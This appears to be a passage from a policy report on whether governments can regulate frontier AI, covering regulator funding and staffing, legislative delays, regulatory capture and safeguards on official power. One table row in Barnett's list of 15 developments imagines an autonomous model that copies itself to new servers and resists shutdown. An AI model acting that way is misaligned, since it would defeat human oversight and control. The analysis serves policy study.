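Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later. Diplomacy has barely reached the first stage. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year. He cannot compel any government to negotiate one, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

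## Whether governments can regulate competently, in time and without abuse

A treaty or a licensing law depends on the officials who apply it. They might know too little about the technology, act too late, come to serve the companies they oversee, or use their powers for political ends.

### Staff, pay and computing power

The main US testing body is CAISI, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a temporary loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares CAISI with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI lists its resources on its website. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives the European staffing figures.

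| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $15 million | £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on computing and infrastructure in a little over three hours as CAISI's entire budget for a year. But testing a model costs far less than building one, and the record of Britain's AISI suggests that a modestly sized body can do useful work. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

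IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal programme and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

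Low pay makes it harder for governments to hire specialists. IFP budgets for a typical salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington. The EU AI Office has advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Leading AI companies have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting any shares.

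More money would not help CAISI immediately. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams and states that none is hiring. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's replacement resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

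Good tests also need a lot of computing. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP's $84 million budget would leave roughly $6 million for computing, enough to rent about 340 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. AISI is much better placed, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing.

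The EU has the strongest legal powers but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when its powers began. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, that unit and the one for regulation and compliance had 71 staff combined, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The planned posts would close about half of the gap between 71 and 160, if the office can fill them.

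Governments can copy AISI, which operates like a start-up and has recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IFP also supports a foundation through which industry and charities could fund some of CAISI's activities, such as fellowships. That would bring in money quickly, but an agency that tests companies should not depend on their donations.

### Laws that arrive after the models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so lawmakers had to add rules for such models, which the original proposal had barely considered.

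The draft SAFE AI Act in the US would take less time, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. A company that released a model every two months would release nine in those 18 months. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 15 (6^1.5) over the same period. Matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in January 2027 would then take about 7 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

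A new regulator needs the wait to hire people, write standards and build tests. The AI Office seems to have used its preparation time well. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the summer's most serious incident, OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, from a company blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

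The EU has also postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness have slowed the whole act. In the United States, the main cause of delay is political. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

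Congress could shorten the delay by passing a broad law and letting the regulator set and update the details. It could also make emergency powers take effect immediately, as the SAFE AI Act would for orders to halt. Both methods give officials more discretion, which increases the risk of abuse. American courts may also reject rules that Congress did not clearly authorise.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

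Barnett examines what governments could lose by waiting. His test is whether they could still impose a halt if they later decided that AI development was too dangerous. He identifies 15 developments that would make this harder, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Development | What goes wrong | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips become untraceable | Smuggling, resale and stockpiling put too many out of sight | Difficult |
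| New chips become untraceable | Production spreads beyond a few factories and suppliers | Difficult |
| Chip monitoring fails | Owners defeat it, or rival states stop trusting it | Reversible |
| Distributed training improves | Developers train one model across many small, permitted clusters | Difficult |
| Algorithms improve | Dangerous models need less and less computing | Almost impossible |
| New methods appear | A new approach, or longer running time, makes training limits ineffective | Almost impossible |
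| Research restrictions fail | Scientists move abroad or work in secret state programmes | Difficult |
| Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases such a model | Anyone with a few chips can run it | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases an autonomous model | It copies itself to new servers and adapts to attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
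| Society comes to depend on AI | Stopping becomes too costly or unpopular | Difficult |
| Companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint and sway public opinion | Reversible |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals cannot confirm that anyone else has stopped | Reversible |
| Enforcement is weak | Leaders are unwilling to punish violations | Reversible |
| Geopolitics changes | AI powers multiply, alliances weaken or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

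Five of these developments are almost impossible to reverse, six are hard to reverse, and four are reversible. The reversible ones mostly depend on political choices, while the first five involve knowledge or software that people can copy.

Barnett also maps how one development leads to another, and eight of the other 14 developments could directly cause someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. A political failure can therefore have permanent effects even if governments later correct it. For example, if two states refuse to inspect each other for three years and one trains a dangerous model in that time, later inspections could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

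Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. His ratings are judgements, and he gives no probabilities or dates. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad and includes any model that could substantially help to build a directly harmful one. Someone who rejects a halt can still accept much of the list, because published weights, for example, are hard to recall whatever one believes about extinction.

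He acknowledges that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and recommends taking inexpensive steps now. Governments could locate existing chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate, and require companies to report capabilities and incidents. They could also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. That last step may have a bigger drawback than it seems, because it would make many researchers and businesses depend on a few cloud companies that a government can monitor.

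### Money, expertise and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. AI companies and their investors have plenty of money to attempt it. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. That is more than eight times CAISI's yearly budget. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

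The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some developers gave large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying his administration for exemptions. It cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had already left his White House post, helped delay the June executive order. He dropped his opposition after the White House cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30. This shows that a well-connected outsider had influence, though Sacks may simply have believed that a long review would harm American companies.

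Congress could require fuller disclosure of lobbying, but the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision prevents it from limiting independent political spending. Congress could also bar officials from joining the companies they regulated until some years after they leave government. Such a ban would make hiring even harder, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or expect to. AISI's chief scientist and chief technology officer both came from the industry.

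Regulators can also become dependent on companies for knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the plane's flight-control software and that the agency had not supervised the company properly. AI testers have less leverage than the aviation agency had, because companies give them access voluntarily. A specialist says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "You have to stay on their good side". A legal right of access would remove that pressure, but the government would still need its own experts to understand what it found.

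Some critics fear a different kind of capture, in which large companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic denied it, but rules can have this effect whatever a company intends. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, mostly dropping smaller ones. The supplier market became about 17% more concentrated.

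Suppose getting a licence for a model costs $20 million. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in that much in less than three hours. A start-up that spent about $14 million training a model at the EU's threshold would pay more for the licence than for the training. The government could charge by revenue, pay for the testing itself or exempt small developers, but an exemption would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

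Industry concentration is a trade-off for people who want tight control. Three developers are easier to supervise than 50, and Barnett regards the concentration of chip supply as an advantage. But each of the three would have more political influence, and a government would find it harder to shut one down if banks and hospitals relied on it.

### How officials could misuse their powers

The June order against Fable 5 took effect within hours. That speed would help in an emergency, but it could also help an official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons.

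Secrecy makes it hard to tell the two apart. The testing framework is unpublished, and De Mooy writes that nobody has published the criteria for joining the list of roughly 100 organisations with early access to new models. An organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model can fix its own software before its competitors do. The Center for American Progress, on the centre-left, warns that a president could secretly give one party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It says he could also hold back a model that competes with one his family has invested in. It does not claim that either has happened.

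The best evidence of political pressure comes from an earlier dispute. In February 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration's allies deny that this dispute influenced the order against Fable 5. They could be right, since British testers had independently found a weakness in the model's safeguards, but outsiders cannot check this without published criteria.

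Free-market critics have similar fears about any approval system. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, describes how China began requiring companies to register algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until a model's political content satisfied them, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel expects an American president to face the same temptation, first setting conditions about cyber weapons and eventually questioning why a model disagrees with federal policy. The comparison has limits, because American companies can challenge such conditions in independent courts under the First Amendment. However, a company that needs approval within weeks might prefer to change its model quietly rather than sue.

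Monitoring computing power creates another opportunity for abuse. A government that checks cloud customers learns which companies, universities and campaign groups are running large computing jobs, and it would learn much more by inspecting the jobs. Intelligence agencies have misused similar access. A court opinion released in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a database of foreign-intelligence surveillance, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Counting only the hours of computing each customer uses, as Egan and Heim propose, would limit the danger but would not reveal what the computers were doing.

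The government is also a major customer for AI. It can reward a cooperative developer with contracts as well as approvals, and it gains if a developer removes limits on military use. The 2025 forum essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that officials could gradually take control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), starting with informal visits to the leading companies. If fewer organisations had such systems, accidents and criminal misuse would be less likely, but one malicious leader could more easily seize power permanently.

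### Informal power compared with legal power

These dangers are a reason to refuse the government new powers only if it has none already. The administration has taken two models offline and delayed a third without a new law. Trump wrote in September that AI needs only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies.

This is why several critics of the administration want Congress to pass a law. The Center for American Progress wants legal limits on any power to restrict a model, possibly including a right for Congress to overrule the president. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, approves of the government's informal testing but told Roll Call he wanted to "put a little more process around it". In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, asks Congress to give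 CAISI more money and protect its work from "political turnover".

Loesel would instead keep voluntary testing at CAISI, which needs no new legal authority. He wrote in May 2026, and his case weakened in June, when voluntary testing did not prevent the government from using compulsion. CAISI tested Fable 5 days before the shutdown but, according to Transformer, had little influence on the decision because senior officials and business leaders were competing for the president's attention.

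A new licensing law would not automatically remove the old powers, so an official who disliked its limits could use export law again. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a domestic model, apart from narrow exceptions. Otherwise, the law could add to a president's power without restraining it.

### Safeguards on the regulator

| Safeguard | How it limits abuse | How it can fail |
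|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Outsiders can see whether officials treat companies alike | Developers train models to score just below the limit |
| Deadline, then release by default | Officials cannot block a model by never deciding | An understaffed regulator lets a dangerous model through |
| Judicial review | A judge can overturn a political decision | The case takes months, or the evidence is secret |
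| Independent regulator | A president cannot dictate decisions about rivals or donors | The president dismisses its members |
| Expiry date | Congress has to reconsider the power | Congress renews it routinely, or lets it lapse at a dangerous time |

De Mooy shows how the government could publish its criteria without revealing its secret tests. Export rules, for example, have long stated which encryption key lengths and processor speeds need a licence, while officials keep their assessment methods classified. She would also limit officials to five decisions, from full release to restriction under a named law, and require written reasons for each. If officials did not decide in time, the model could go on sale unless the government invoked a specific power to stop it.

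Courts have restrained the executive in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the order against Fable 5 ended before any court could rule on it. A law could require a hearing within a few days and let judges with security clearance see the evidence, though judges would still usually defer to the executive on national security.

The United States traditionally used independent commissions to limit political interference. But in 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions, and the Supreme Court let him keep two of the dismissed members out of office while they challenged their removal. CAISI has also moved away from independence. The administration planned to have three of its senior officials report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*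 (2026). ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think closer ties might bring it more influence and money. The administration had already stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, which makes the critics' fear more plausible.

Expiry dates have a mixed record. In 2012, 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed the law behind the database that the FBI misused, though the last renewal added restrictions on FBI searches. Congress let a different surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, lapse in 2020. For AI, an expiry date of two or three years would also force lawmakers to update technical definitions, which would be obsolete by then.

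Published criteria and written reasons deserve priority because they require few resources and the other safeguards work poorly without them. A judge cannot properly review an unexplained decision, and Congress needs to know how a power has been used before it can sensibly renew it.

### Who oversees the government's own AI

Most of the rules discussed so far apply to companies, but governments also develop and use AI. The US government has pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kratsios, who defends federal science policy before Congress, would also supervise some of the officials who test AI for danger.

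Governments' most sensitive AI programmes have the least outside supervision. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The White House budget office's rules of April 2025 require American agencies to test high-impact AI systems and list their uses of AI, but exempt national security systems. The National Security Agency also has a conflict of interest, because it helps decide which new models need review and also hacks foreign computers. If it gets early access to a powerful hacking model, it could report the flaws it finds so that companies can fix them, or keep them for its own use. It once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and the tool it built to exploit that flaw was stolen and later used in the WannaCry attack.

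The usual internal check on federal agencies is their inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the administration, says Trump has removed more of them than all other presidents combined, and that their offices have lost about 12% of their staff. Congressional committees can also examine secret programmes, but they have few technical experts and depend on agencies to tell them which programmes exist.

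A partial remedy is to separate the regulation of a technology from its promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it and gave safety to a separate regulator. Congress did not extend that regulator's authority to weapons plants, where the Energy Department supervised its own contractors. In 1989 the FBI raided the department's Rocky Flats plant near Denver, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A safety board that Congress created in 1988 can inspect weapons plants and publish recommendations, but it cannot order changes or impose fines.

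Congress could create a stronger oversight board for AI, staffed by specialists who have security clearances and a legal right to examine any government model and report to both parties. The executive branch would resist, especially if the board could halt a military project. Barnett points out that secrecy about government AI work would also undermine an international agreement, because even a state with no hidden AI programme would need to give other countries evidence that it has none. If a law stopped only private companies, their researchers and chips could move to a government laboratory, and the work could continue there.
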